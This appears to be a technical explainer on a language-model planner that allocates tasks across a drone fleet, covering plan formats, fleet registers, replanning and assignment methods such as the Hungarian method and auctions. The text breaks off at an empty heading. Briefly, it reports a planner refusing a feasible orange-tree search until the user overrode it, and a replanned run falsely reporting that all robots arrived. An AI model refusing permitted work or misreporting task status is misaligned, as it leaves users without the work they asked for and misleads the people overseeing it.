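# One Language-Model Planner for a Fleet of Drones: Allocating Tasks, Adding Aircraft and Keeping Control

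## What a central planner does and what stays the same when drones are added

Most small drones can fly a given route by themselves, so a person only has to decide where each one should go and what it should do there. A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, can take over part of that work by turning a sentence such as "photograph the north roof" into a list of flight commands. With several drones, someone or something must also decide which drone does which job and in what order. This is called allocation. A language model acts as a central planner when it handles allocation for the whole fleet without steering any aircraft itself.

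The common claim that planning software for two drones can direct five or ten without a redesign is mostly right. It is easy to confuse with the separate claim that the plans stay good as the fleet grows.

### From a sentence to the motors

Suppose the caretaker of a factory site types "check the north roof and the car park". Two drones, A and B, are standing on their charging pads. Along with the request, the planner receives two pieces of text. One is the fleet register, a fixed list of the drones it may use, with the abilities and limits of each: both carry a camera and can fly for 25 minutes. The other is the state snapshot, which gives the situation at that moment: A is beside the north building with 80% battery, B is at the gate with 65%. From this the planner has to infer that "check" means taking pictures, that the sentence contains two jobs, and that the jobs can run at the same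 time. Its answer is a plan:

| Step | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take off to 30 m | Take off to 40 m |
| 2 | Fly to the north roof | Fly to the car park |
| 3 | Photograph the roof | Photograph the car park |
| 4 | Return and land | Return and land |

A plan check, which is a fixed program outside the model, accepts or refuses each command before it reaches a drone. An ordinary program, the executor, then works through the table. It sends A the take-off command, waits until A's instruments show 30 metres, then sends A's next command, and it does the same for B at the same time. Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026) describe a one-drone system built this way in *PEACE*. A single call to the model produces the complete list of commands, the executor sends them in order, and the model runs again only if a command fails. For the request "Take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters",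 the plan is two commands, takeoff(5) and forward(3).

The autopilot, which sits below the executor, is the onboard software that keeps the drone stable and flies it to the points it is given. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, estimates the aircraft's position and tilt from sensor data and corrects both by adjusting the motors. ArduPilot's *Aggressive Rate Loop Tuning* uses an example loop rate of 400 hertz, which allows a correction every 2.5 milliseconds.

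Language models are far slower than the autopilot. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, connected eleven models to simulated drones and found that the median reply took between 0.6 and 3.1 seconds, depending on the model, with no upper limit on reply time. Their safety checks added 0.12 milliseconds. If a gust pushes drone B sideways over the car park, its autopilot can make between 240 and 1,240 corrections in the time the planner typically takes to reply once. The autopilot handles the gust without reporting it to the planner, whose input isn't needed.

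In many systems the language model also does the executor's job, sending one command, reading the result and sending the next. Ramos Silva and Burke found that models failed most often at this. In one test, the drone had to hover for about ten seconds. Only 26 of 110 trials came within two seconds of that, and 53 ended the hover before eight seconds had passed. A language model has no clock and can let time pass only by making another call. Ordinary code is better suited to waiting, timing and confirming that a step has finished.

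In *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs*, a survey of language-guided flight, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish continuous steering, where each action is a set of speeds and turning rates, from manoeuvres such as "fly forward 2 meters" or flight to a given point. A planner works with manoeuvres because steering commands need renewing faster than it can reply.

### What "without structural change" means

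Now the caretaker buys a third drone. The model, its written instructions and its tools (the commands it may issue) stay the same. So does the planning loop, in which the model reads the request, writes a plan, passes it to the check and the executor, and plans again if something fails. The fleet register gets a new entry, the snapshot gets a new line and the plan may get a new column. Adding a drone without structural change means that the text going in and out gets longer while the program stays the same.

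This works because part of the text given to the model stays fixed and part is rebuilt for each call. In Uysal and colleagues' system, the fixed part holds the tools, the mission rules and the required output format, while the rebuilt part holds the request and the current state of the drone and its surroundings. Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation*, use the same division for a simulated rescue team of ground robots and drones. Their system rebuilds the state from a shared map at every call instead of appending each exchange to the last, so the text doesn't grow as the mission goes on, though it still grows with the size of the team.

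*One For All* (2025) adapted a planner for a single farm robot to work with several. Most of the architecture stayed the same, but the model received the description files of all the robots and selected the ones a mission needed. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026), each simulated drone published a machine-readable description of its state and commands in a directory that the model could search. New kinds of drone can join that directory without changes to the core management software.

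Adding a second drone is harder than adding a third. In a one-drone system, the command takeoff(5) doesn't need to name an aircraft. With two drones, A and B, an executor that sends commands strictly in order would leave B on its pad until A had landed. A fleet planner therefore needs an aircraft identifier in every command and a way to mark steps that run in parallel. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that directs twenty simulated ground robots and uses "sequence" and "parallel" blocks, which can be nested. Anyone who expects to add a second drone should build identifiers and a way to mark parallel steps into the one-drone system.

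A new type of machine can also require changes to the system. When *One For All* added a robot arm, the arm needed a new file listing the actions it could perform. A third camera drone only adds a line to the register, but a drone with a winch brings commands that the planner has never had and the plan check has never tested.

None of this guarantees good plans, because an unchanged program can still receive an input too long for it to handle well. Mendoza and colleagues say that one way a central model fails is that its reasoning gets worse as the number of robots and targets grows. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems*, a 2025 survey by Li, An and colleagues, found that performance declined measurably in most systems as the number of robots or the length of the text grew, and that few systems had been tested with more than about ten robots.

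### Three arrangements that share one description

"One model runs the fleet" can describe three quite different systems.

The caretaker's planner only allocates tasks. It runs once per request, perhaps again after a failure, and conventional software flies the drones. In *UAV-SwarmAgent*, Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues (2026) built a similar planner for up to five simulated drones. A model at the ground station marks places worth inspecting on an aerial map and calls a fixed tool, which divides them among the aircraft. Each drone also has its own software agent, which judges camera pictures but does not steer, so the number of models is a poor guide to how control is arranged. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (2026) splits the planner's work among five specialised agents, but that work is still allocation. One agent selects the drones and prepares their commands for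 an operator to confirm.

In the next arrangement, the model acts as a shared pilot and picks every drone's next move. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, gave one model the camera views of four drones in a single prompt. The model returned one action for each drone: fly towards a point in the picture, turn on the spot, pause to think or declare arrival. Each call moves the whole fleet by one step. Checking the north roof this way would take many calls, and both drones would hover while waiting for each reply.

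The third arrangement is a commander with sub-agents. The commander writes an order for each drone in ordinary language, such as "go to the sign at the far left and read it". A separate model flies each drone from that drone's camera view, so a fleet of four drones has five models running. The commander revises its orders every few steps and whenever a sub-agent reports that it has finished.

Park and colleagues write that their agent extends to several drones "without modification". This is true in the sense of the previous section, because the actions and the loop stay the same. But every off-the-shelf model they tried succeeded more often as a commander than as a shared pilot. Shared piloting did worse because a slow model holds up the whole fleet when it has to choose all four moves, and because some smaller models returned the same action for all four camera views. A planner that only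 allocates tasks chooses no moves, so it cannot fail in either way, but it can fail in others, such as marking the wrong building or giving one job to two drones.

A success rate measured for one arrangement is no evidence about another. Park and colleagues did not test a planner that hands its plan to conventional software to fly, so their figures cannot show how well the caretaker's system would work. When judging a product, it is useful to know how often the model runs during a flight and exactly what it outputs.

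### Other ways to dispatch a fleet

Dispatch is the broader problem of deciding which drone serves which task, when it leaves, what route it takes and how the fleet shares energy and radio capacity. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (Han, Quan and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on dispatch and sorts the methods into four types.

Pipeline dispatch handles a mission in ordered stages: interpreting the request, splitting it into tasks, assigning them, planning routes, scheduling and monitoring. Each stage produces a result that someone can inspect before the next begins. In global assignment dispatch, one central program uses the state of the whole fleet to plan tasks, routes and timing together. This can find better combinations but depends on complete and current information. In decentralized agentic dispatch, the drones choose their own tasks, using what they observe locally and short messages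 to and from their neighbours. Divide-and-conquer dispatch splits a large mission into regions, roles or time windows, solves each piece separately and then reconciles the results. Problems tend to appear at the borders between pieces, where two drones may cover the same strip or both may miss it.

Han and colleagues expect real systems to mix the types, and the caretaker's system does. It is a pipeline from request to landing, but its allocation stage is a small global assignment because the planner considers both drones and both jobs at once. If the site grew to cover a whole port, someone might divide it into zones. For all four types, Han and colleagues consider the language model "most defensible when it remains above direct flight control", where it can interpret requests and call other programs that determine what is physically possible. By that standard, the shared pilot is the hardest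 arrangement to defend, although even there a conventional controller turns the model's choices into flight.

Two of the alternatives need no language model. The first is a conventional dispatch program, which takes jobs as structured data (coordinates, deadlines, battery limits) and computes who goes where. If the program is deterministic, it returns the same answer whenever it is given the same numbers. It would be the better choice if the caretaker wanted the same twelve points photographed every morning. The second is to have the drones bid for jobs. Each drone estimates how well it suits a job from distance, remaining energy and deadline, the drones exchange bids, and a fixed rule determines the winner. This avoids a weakness of every central scheme, which Li and colleagues describe as a bottleneck in large groups and a single point of failure. However, the aircraft have to communicate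 more, and there are more ways for their information to disagree.

### Why use a language model, and what it costs

The case for using a language model is that it can interpret requests nobody wrote down in advance. Mendoza and colleagues give the example "check whether anyone is still on Main Street", which someone or something has to turn into places to visit and things to look for. Conventional methods typically depend on specialists to formulate each problem, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *MultiUAV-Plat*, but a firefighter or a caretaker is not such a specialist. In Sautenkov and colleagues' simulations, the operator gave only a sentence such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire", with no location, and the length of that input did not depend on the number of drones. The fleet found the incident in 244 of 255 missions.

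One drawback is delay. A single reply may take a second or two, but a fleet plan can need a long reply or several in a row. In *SkySim* (2026), the average time from a typed command to a usable list of coordinates rose from 34 to 50 seconds as the simulated swarm grew. A separate safety filter ran 20 times a second during planning, so drones already in the air stayed protected. Sautenkov and colleagues measured about 140 seconds plus 6.7 seconds per drone, but that includes simulating the flight and analysing the pictures. Such delays hardly matter for a roof inspection, but when people are moving away from a fire, the information the planner started with may be out of date before the plan is ready.

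The other drawback is errors that are hard to foresee. Ramos Silva and Burke stress that the same request can produce different commands on different occasions, so a successful rehearsal does not guarantee that the next run will succeed. In an early prototype by Sautenkov and colleagues, the model wrote its own routing code. One model silently rescaled the map coordinates, which shifted every route, and the team moved that work into a fixed tool. Zhang and colleagues assembled 1,500 simulated tasks, of which an agent designed for drone fleets passed 57.9% and a general-purpose agent passed 30.6%.

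The software around the model accounts for much of the difference between good and bad results. Iannoli and colleagues tested six models that were current at the start of 2026 and found them unreliable even on simple fleet tasks unless they had planning tools and automatic corrective prompts. In Sautenkov and colleagues' comparison, the three newer models completed the planning procedure in all 135 missions, but they did not have to do the route arithmetic. The two studies used different tasks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the tools.

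Some errors can occur only in a fleet. In three of the 13 simulation runs in which a language model wrote the plans, Tuzov and colleagues found a saved plan that sent an extra robot to a pickup already assigned to another. The robots still finished their tasks, but both assignments were valid under the plan format. The caretaker's planner could likewise send both A and B to the north roof, and a plan check that examined one command at a time would not detect the duplication.

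## Describing the fleet and the request to the planner

A planner is limited by what its input contains about each drone and what its output format can express. PEACE, the one-drone system of Uysal and colleagues, is a useful starting point because it keeps both input and output short. Its single model call returns a few sentences of reasoning followed by an ordered list of typed tool calls. Each tool call has named inputs of a set type, so a height must be a number, and a program can reject the list if it isn't.

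Uysal and colleagues tried 108 requests in simulation and described patterns rather than success rates. Plans were most reliable when each number in the request matched a tool input, as in "Fly to position x=3, y=4, z=3". The model could also break a path into points if the request gave the shape and the edge length.

### The same kind of plan for three drones

Suppose the caretaker's third drone, C, has a winch. The fleet register then looks like this:

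| Identifier | Sensor | Payload | Minutes of flight left | Home point (metres east and north of the gate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Colour camera | None | 20 | North building (40, 180) |
| B | Colour and thermal camera | None | 16 | Gate (0, 0) |
| C | Colour camera | Winch, up to 0.5 kg | 18 | Workshop (150, 60) |

The minutes of flight left change constantly, so they strictly belong to the state snapshot. The program that assembles the planner's input copies in the current values at each call.

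The caretaker types: "Photograph the north roof, look for hot spots on the boiler house, and when the roof is done, lower the spare radio onto it." A matching plan could be:

```
[
 {"id": 1, "drone": "A", "do": "take_off", "height_m": 30, "after": []},
 {"id": 2, "drone": "A", "do": "photograph", "place": "north_roof", "after": [1]},
 {"id": 3, "drone": "A", "do": "return_and_land", "after": [2]},
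 {"id": 4, "drone": "B", "do": "take_off", "height_m": 40, "after": []},
 {"id": 5, "drone": "B", "do": "thermal_scan", "place": "boiler_house", "after": [4]},
 {"id": 6, "drone": "B", "do": "return_and_land", "after": [5]},
 {"id": 7, "drone": "C", "do": "take_off", "height_m": 50, "after": [3]},
 {"id": 8, "drone": "C", "do": "lower_load", "place": "north_roof", "after": [7]},
 {"id": 9, "drone": "C", "do": "return_and_land", "after": [8]}
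]
```

Each line names a drone, an action and the lines that must finish first. Lines 1 and 4 have no prerequisites, so A and B take off together. C waits for line 3 because A must be clear of the roof before C arrives. *OSDAG* (2026), a scheduler for robot teams, requires much the same fields for every task: robot, action, object, destination and dependencies.

All places need to be measured from the same origin. If each drone measured from its own pad, x=3, y=4 would be a different spot for each of the three drones, and a geofence drawn around the take-off point, as in PEACE, would enclose a different area for each.

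A start condition such as "after line 3" is safer than a start time because C will wait if A takes 40 seconds longer than expected. If a job needs a clock time, the executor has to enforce it, since the model has no clock.

*TACOS* (Nazzari, Rubinacci and Lovera, 2025) describes a system that directs several drones from a plan that leaves out the order of tasks. One model writes a list of tasks with an explanation, and a second model works out the timing and gives each drone its next command. When the second model wasn't given the explanation, the system succeeded less often in simulations with 6, 12 and 20 drones, and it tended to run tasks one after another when they could have run together. Apparently, some of the information about order was only in the explanation. An "after" field puts that information in the plan, where an ordinary program can read it.

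The executor also has to run each drone's actions separately. In the ground-robot system of Tuzov and colleagues, the executor merges simple moves in a "parallel" block into one joint command, but it runs longer sequences inside the block one after another. Under that rule, B would stay on its pad until A had landed, even though the plan marked their work as parallel. Schnell, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Framework for Closed-Loop Multi-UAV Planning and Execution*, avoid this by sending each drone's list of actions to its own executor.

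A plan can pass a format check without doing what the operator asked. In Tuzov and colleagues' tests, an operator asked for robots in a column, and the format check accepted the model's plan to place them side by side in a line 4.5 metres wide. Five locally run model configurations passed between 70.0% and 87.3% of attempts on their offline benchmark, but the benchmark has a similar gap. One navigation case checks that the plan names the right robots but not that it sends them to the right coordinates.

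### How much of the plan a failure reopens

When a command fails in PEACE, the system replans, up to a limit. With one drone, no other aircraft is flying, but in a fleet of three, A and C may be halfway through their jobs when B's command fails. The snapshot therefore has to include each drone's current job, and the designer has to decide which drones' plans to reopen.

In a rescue exercise by Schnell and colleagues, two drones searched for a missing person while a third waited with a first-aid kit. Finding the person triggered a new plan for all three, in which the searchers flew home and the third took off. In RobotFleet, an open-source framework by Gupta, Asbery and colleagues (2025), a robot attempts a failed task up to three times before requesting a new plan from the central planner.

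A reasonable rule for the caretaker's fleet is to replan for one drone if no other drone's line depends on the line that failed, and for all of them otherwise. If B's thermal camera fails, A and C can carry on. If A cannot photograph the roof, line 3 changes, which also affects C's delivery. The whole fleet should also get a new plan when a drone drops out, because other drones have to take over its jobs.

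Whichever rule applies, the new plan should cover only unfinished work. The planner in *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Borate, Rai B and colleagues, 2025) reconsiders only tasks that the robots have not marked as completed. The program should also keep the original request for comparison. In one of Tuzov and colleagues' runs, replanning removed a robot from the group whose arrival the system checked. The system then reported "All agents arrived" while that robot, which the original request included, was still at its starting position.

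A new plan may also begin with a take-off command for a drone that is already in the air. Uysal and colleagues had problems with the order in which PEACE armed the drone and took control of it, and they concluded that each tool should establish its own preconditions instead of relying on the planner to order the steps correctly.

### Putting drones on the register

*One For All*, the farm planner, used the simplest method, giving the model the files of both its robots. The wheeled robot could drive to a location, read the temperature, take a thermal image and measure carbon dioxide, and the arm could move, detect objects and take pictures. The requests did not name a robot, but the model almost always picked the right one.

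That is encouraging, but the choice was easy because the two machines had so little in common. Each request also went to a single robot, and the team left missions for several robots to future work. Seven of the ten requests the team lists produced a matching plan. One of the three requests that failed had worked in the team's earlier tests with the wheeled robot alone. The cause is unclear, but anyone who adds a drone should run the old requests again.

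RobotFleet has a more formal registration step. The user writes a short file with the robot's name, abilities and network address, and adds or removes the robot with a typed command. A shared description of the world consists of plain statements such as "The kitchen has 2 cups." Each robot stores its own coordinates for the named places, so the planner can refer to "the kitchen" without converting between maps.

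When Gupta and colleagues use a solver for allocation, a program uses keywords in a task's description to determine which abilities the task needs, then compares them with the abilities listed in the register. This matching depends on consistent wording, so the program could miss a match if the register listed B's camera as "infrared" and the task called for "thermal".

The planner's input can leave out each drone's autopilot and network address. Michel, Döschl and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper with the same title as Schnell and colleagues', describe a real fleet in which two drones ran PX4 and a larger one ran ArduPilot. A separate module for each drone translated the planned actions into commands for its flight controller, so the planner doesn't need to know which autopilot a drone has.

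A register can be closed, so that only a person can add drones, or open, so that drones can join while the system runs. TACOS writes a new plan when a drone becomes available and carries over the unfinished tasks. The Web-of-Drones framework of Iannoli and colleagues has a searchable directory where the model can find drones not named in its instructions. In *OmniDroneX*, Yen, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) go further and propose a marketplace where drones, sensors and charging stations from different owners combine for a mission, though this is an untested design and research agenda.

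A closed register is the better default for a fleet with one owner. The plan check can reject any identifier that is not on a short list, and nobody has to decide during a flight whether to trust a new drone. But even a closed register goes out of date because, as Yen and colleagues point out, a drone's abilities change with the equipment it carries. If someone takes the winch off C, its entry is wrong until someone corrects it. In *Leveraging LLMs for Mission Planning in Precision Agriculture* (2025), which describes the one-robot system behind the farm planner, the robot checks its own configuration and readiness before it accepts a plan. This can catch an outdated entry before take-off.

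### Fixed tools or code written by the model

PEACE, TACOS and the Web-of-Drones framework give the model a fixed set of commands. TACOS has only five: take off, land, go to a point, start tracking a target and stop tracking it. In RobotFleet and the system of Borate and colleagues, the planner instead sends each robot a task in ordinary language, and a language model assigned to that robot writes a short program using the robot's own functions. This keeps the planner's input short, and a new skill has to be added in only one place.

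The evidence for written code is limited. In one test by Borate and colleagues, someone knocked an object off a walking robot, and a second robot had to pick it up and put it back. The robots recovered in nine of ten trials. In RobotFleet's demonstrations with real robots, people controlled the arm remotely during grasping because the learned grasping software failed too often.

For drones, the main objection is that a plan check can inspect a list of known commands much more easily than a new program. Ramos Silva and Burke raise another concern about DroneServer, their interface between language models and drones. Before a dangerous command such as cutting the motors, DroneServer sends the model a warning with a one-time code, which the model must return to confirm the command. A program written by the model could return the code without the model reading the warning. They did not test this,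 but the risk is a good reason to prefer fixed tools.

Fixed tools still leave the model to do any reasoning between the commands. In a simulated irrigation job, Iannoli and colleagues asked models to collect sensor readings and apply a fixed rule about average humidity and temperature. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected all the readings in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%. A calculation that is the same every time should be part of a tool. *One For All* took a similar approach when its model could not work out usable camera positions around a plant. The team created a single action for the whole job and had conventional software carry it out.

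The model's input must include a description of every tool. DroneServer offers 98 tools, whose descriptions total about 23,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The harness sends all the descriptions with every request. For the small models that Ramos Silva and Burke ran on a laptop, the descriptions filled 60% to 73% of the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Across all their scored trials, 39 of the tools went unused.

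On three of the laptop models, the team then tested two ways to shorten the list: a fixed set of 25 tools, and tool search, in which the model loads a tool's description only when it needs it. Each model made 15 attempts per setting.

| | All 98 tools | 25 tools | Tool search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of first request (tokens) | Over 20,000 | About 6,000 | About 1,600 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, passed | 4 | 2 | 4 |
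| Gemma 4 E4B, passed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, passed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the three models replied faster with fewer tools, but only Gemma with the fixed set improved on the measure the team had chosen in advance. No failure came from a missing tool. A short tool list saves space and time, but it does not make a weak model plan well.

For a fleet, the design of the tools matters more than their number. Copying DroneServer's 98 tools for each aircraft would require 294 descriptions for three drones, or about 69,000 tokens. If each tool instead takes the drone's identifier as an input, the same 98 descriptions serve any number of drones. The caretaker's plan above uses only five commands.

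### State in the input or state on request

Like PEACE, TACOS puts the current state into the model's input, with one entry per drone for its mode (unavailable, idle, flying or tracking), position and velocity. The model can use this to pick the nearest idle drone, but the input doesn't include battery levels, so that drone could have only four minutes of flight left.

In the Web-of-Drones framework, the model uses four basic tools to list the available devices, read a property such as battery level, change a setting and trigger an action. Because it retrieves information only as needed, the first input stays short even when the directory is long. However, each tool result is added to the input for the next call, so the input grows during the mission. Readings taken one after another also describe different moments, unlike those in PEACE's snapshot.

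The model may also fail to request information. Iannoli and colleagues had to add automatic reminders for when a model treated a task as complete without checking or tried to finish while drones were still in the air.

The state of three drones fits in three lines, so the caretaker's planner should receive all three every time. Letting the planner request more information makes sense for bulky material that few jobs need, such as pictures or detailed maps. For a fleet of hundreds, a program could first select the relevant drones and send the model only their state.

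### Unclear, impossible and conflicting requests

A request may lack a detail the plan needs. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) gives the example of a pilot who wants to check all forests within 5 km of Purdue University but does not say how many drones to use. When the pilot adds "I have 5 UAVs for the mission", the model fills in that one field and keeps the rest. This is safer than reinterpreting the whole request, which could change details the pilot had already settled.

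Ambiguity in a request is harder to notice. In *One For All*, when a request was too vague, the planner returned no plan and gave the user a message saying it did not understand. In other cases, vague wording led, without warning, to a valid plan that differed slightly from what the user wanted.

In *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026), two models interpret the same request separately. One writes the plan and the other writes a formal statement of what the plan must achieve. The system checks that both found the same number of tasks before it continues. A fleet planner could use this kind of comparison to decide when to ask the caretaker for clarification. If one model reads "check the roofs" as two jobs and the other as three, the planner should ask which roofs to check.

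Too many questions are a nuisance, and Zuzuárregui and Carpin list tedious confirmation requests among the problems of existing systems. The planner should ask when the possible meanings would send drones to different places, or when the action is hard to undo, such as lowering a load. Otherwise it can choose the most likely meaning and show it with the plan. Experiments offer little guidance on when a drone planner should ask. Ramos Silva and Burke, for instance, did not test ambiguous instructions.

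Some requests are impossible for the fleet. Borate and colleagues' planner sorts requests into four classes: independent tasks, tasks that must follow one another, tasks that require close coordination between robots, and infeasible tasks. It can also give a job to a person. When a ball missed its box and no robot could pick it up, the planner prompted the user to put it in, and the robots then completed the delivery in all five trials.

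A model's judgement of what is feasible is not reliable enough to be used alone. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed abilities that software agents needed for their tasks and found that recognising the problem and stopping was still a major challenge for them. No model was best both at completing feasible tasks and at stopping on infeasible ones. When Ramos Silva and Burke ordered models to fly a drone to a point 50 km away, outside the permitted zone, the models declined in 48 of 110 trials. In the other 62, they issued the command and the server refused it.

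Models can also refuse feasible requests. *One For All* had trouble with a request to find an orange tree because its map of the farm contained only pistachio trees, although the robot had every action it needed for the search. The user had to tell it to plan regardless of the map. A planner should therefore give a reason when it refuses, so the user knows whether the robot lacks an ability or the planner lacks information.

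A fixed program can settle the clear cases by comparing the plan with the register. *OSDAG* accepts a task only if the action is on that robot's list and the object is within its reach, and otherwise has the model write a new plan. The response to a failed match is just as important. If the solver in RobotFleet finds no valid allocation, the system assigns tasks to the robots in turn. In the caretaker's fleet, that could send A to deliver a radio it cannot carry, so the planner should report the problem instead.

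The plan format needs a place for such reports. Tuzov and colleagues include an "idle" action that can carry a reason for involving a person. But if a block contains an idle action, their executor replaces the whole block with that action, so declining one job can cancel the others. It would be better for the caretaker if the plan listed refused jobs separately. B could still inspect the boiler house while the caretaker finds another way to deliver the radio.

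Two requests can conflict when they need the same drone. Suppose B is scanning the boiler house when a second person asks for a thermal picture of the transformer. B has the only thermal camera, and neither the register nor the snapshot shows which job is more urgent. In TACOS, the user can state whether a new instruction takes priority over the current one. The planner's fixed rules can also include a standing order of priority, such as first aid before inspections. If neither settles the matter, the planner should let B finish its current job and ask.

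## Assigning requests to drones

When several drones are free and several requests are waiting, sending each drone to the nearest job can cause a lot of unnecessary flying. A solver, a conventional program that computes the best allocation from numbers such as flight times, avoids this and takes only a fraction of a second for a small fleet. But a solver cannot read the caretaker's sentence, so the designer has to decide how to divide the allocation between the language model and the solver.

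### The assignment problem

This example has three free drones, numbered 1 to 3, and three requests, R1 to R3. The table gives the flight time in minutes from each drone to each request.

| | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Drone 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Drone 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Write c(i,j) for the minutes drone i needs to reach request j, and let x(i,j) be 1 if drone i gets request j and 0 if it doesn't. The assignment problem is then:

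```
Lowest total time:  minimise the sum of c(i,j) · x(i,j) over all pairs
Lowest makespan:    minimise the largest c(i,j) · x(i,j) of any pair

Conditions:         for each request j:  x(1,j) + x(2,j) + x(3,j) = 1
                    for each drone i:    x(i,1) + x(i,2) + x(i,3) ≤ 1
```

The conditions give every request exactly one drone and every drone at most one request. Total time measures how much the fleet flies. The makespan is the time until the last drone has finished, which matters more when someone needs all the results together. (To keep the example small, a drone counts as finished when it arrives.)

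The obvious method is nearest first. It finds the shortest time in the table, assigns that drone to that request, removes both from the table, and repeats. Here it sends drone 1 to R1 (4 minutes) and drone 3 to R3 (6), which leaves drone 2 with R2 (9), for a total of 19 minutes. The best allocation sends drone 1 to R2 (5), drone 2 to R1 (5) and drone 3 to R3 (6), for a total of 16. Drone 1 flies one minute longer so that drone 2 can fly four minutes less. The makespan also falls, from 9 minutes to 6.

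The plan with the lowest total time doesn't always have the lowest makespan. Suppose drone A needs 1 minute to reach the first request and 6 to reach the second, while drone B needs 6 and 10. Sending A to the first request and B to the second gives the lowest total, 11 minutes, with a makespan of 10. Swapping them raises the total to 12 minutes but cuts the makespan to 6.

### Finding the best allocation

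A program could try all six ways of allocating three requests to three drones, but with ten of each there are 3,628,800. The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the allocation with the best total without trying them all.

It starts by subtracting the smallest number in each row from that whole row. The rows lose 4, 5 and 6 and become (0, 1, 5), (0, 4, 5) and (2, 1, 0). It then does the same for each column. Only the R2 column has no zero yet, so it loses 1:

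| | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Drone 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Drone 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The next step is to find a set of zeros with one in each row and one in each column. The zeros for drone 1 with R2, drone 2 with R1 and drone 3 with R3 form such a set, so this allocation has the lowest total time. Every complete allocation uses one number from each row and each column, so the subtractions lowered all six totals by 4 + 5 + 6 + 1 = 16 minutes. No number in the reduced table is negative, so no allocation can take less than 16 minutes, and this one takes exactly 16 because its numbers are all zero.

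If the zeros don't form a complete set, the method covers all of them with as few row and column lines as possible and finds the smallest uncovered number. It subtracts that number from every uncovered entry, adds it to every entry where two lines cross, and searches again.

An auction in which the drones work out their own bids can reach the same answer. Each request has a price in minutes, starting at zero. A drone without a job adds each request's price to its own flight time for that request and picks the request with the lowest sum. It then raises that request's price by the gap between its lowest and second-lowest sums, plus a small fixed step, here 0.25 minutes. If another drone held the request, that drone loses it and bids again.

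| Bidder | Sums for R1, R2, R3 | Takes | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 4, 5, 9 | R1 | 1.25 |
| Drone 2 | 6.25, 9, 10 | R1, from drone 1 | 4.25 |
| Drone 1 | 8.25, 5, 9 | R2 | 3.5 |
| Drone 3 | 12.25, 10.5, 6 | R3 | 4.75 |

The auction's total can exceed the best possible total by at most the step times the number of drones, or 0.75 minutes. Since all the flight times are whole minutes, the auction's total must be the best possible. Without prices, a program that gave R1, R2 and R3 in turn to the lowest bidder would leave drone 2 with R3 and a total of 21 minutes, which is worse than nearest first. A central planner has all the flight times in one place, so it can use the Hungarian method. Auctions suit fleets in which each drone works out its own flight times.

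Finding the lowest makespan requires a different search. A program sets a time limit, keeps only the pairs within it, and tests whether they still allow a complete allocation. In the example, a limit of 7 minutes works, a limit of 5 leaves R3 without a drone, and a limit of 6 works, so the lowest makespan is 6 minutes. *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this search to match ten simulated drones to ten squares on a map.

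### Missing sensors and low batteries

Suppose R1 needs a thermal camera and drone 2 has none. The 16-minute plan no longer works because it sends drone 2 to R1. If a program checks abilities only after the allocation, it can block that flight, but the other two drones already have jobs, so R1 gets no drone. If the program rules out the pair beforehand, by replacing the 5 with a huge number, the Hungarian method returns the nearest-first plan, which serves all three requests in 19 minutes and is now the best available.

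Gupta and colleagues handle abilities this way in RobotFleet's solver, which fixes x(i,j) at 0 for any robot that lacks an ability the task needs. But their solver minimises the largest number of tasks on any one robot, which is 1 in every one-to-one allocation of three requests to three drones. A 26-minute plan would therefore score the same as the 16-minute one. If flight times vary across a fleet, the formula should include them.

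Considering each drone's capabilities when assigning requests can also reduce flight time. *Mission Capability-Aware UAV Swarm Coordination for Autonomous Disaster Response* (2026) reports an average flight time of about 18 minutes with a method that weighs each drone's capabilities and workload, compared with 21 minutes for a greedy rule, 25 for a rule based on distance and 30 for random choice.

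The program should also check that a drone has enough battery left for the flight out, the task, the flight home and a reserve. Suppose drone B has 16 minutes of flight left and a request needs 5 minutes out, 4 minutes of scanning and 5 minutes back. With a 3-minute reserve, the total is 17 minutes, so the program should rule out B for this request, even though B could reach the place and do the job.

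Zhang and colleagues apply the rule in units of energy, because flying and searching draw different power. Their simulated drones fly at 15 metres per second on 200 watts, search on 150 watts and keep 30 kilojoules (kJ) in reserve. Consider a drone with 120 kJ left and a meadow that is 1.5 km from the drone and 4 km from the base:

| Item | Time and power | Energy (kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Flight out | 100 s at 200 W | 20.0 |
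| Search | 60 s at 150 W | 9.0 |
| Flight home | 267 s at 200 W | 53.3 |
| Reserve | | 30.0 |
| Total | | 112.3 |

The drone may go. If the same square were dense forest, the search would take 120 seconds and raise the total to 121.3 kJ, so the drone would not be allowed to go. The simulation has no wind, so using the rule outdoors requires a larger reserve or flight times that account for forecast wind.

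Their program is stricter than the rule requires because it considers only squares that every drone in the group can search and return from. One drone with a weak battery therefore limits which squares all ten can be assigned. Ruling out individual pairs, as with the missing camera, would avoid this.

### Several stops for each drone

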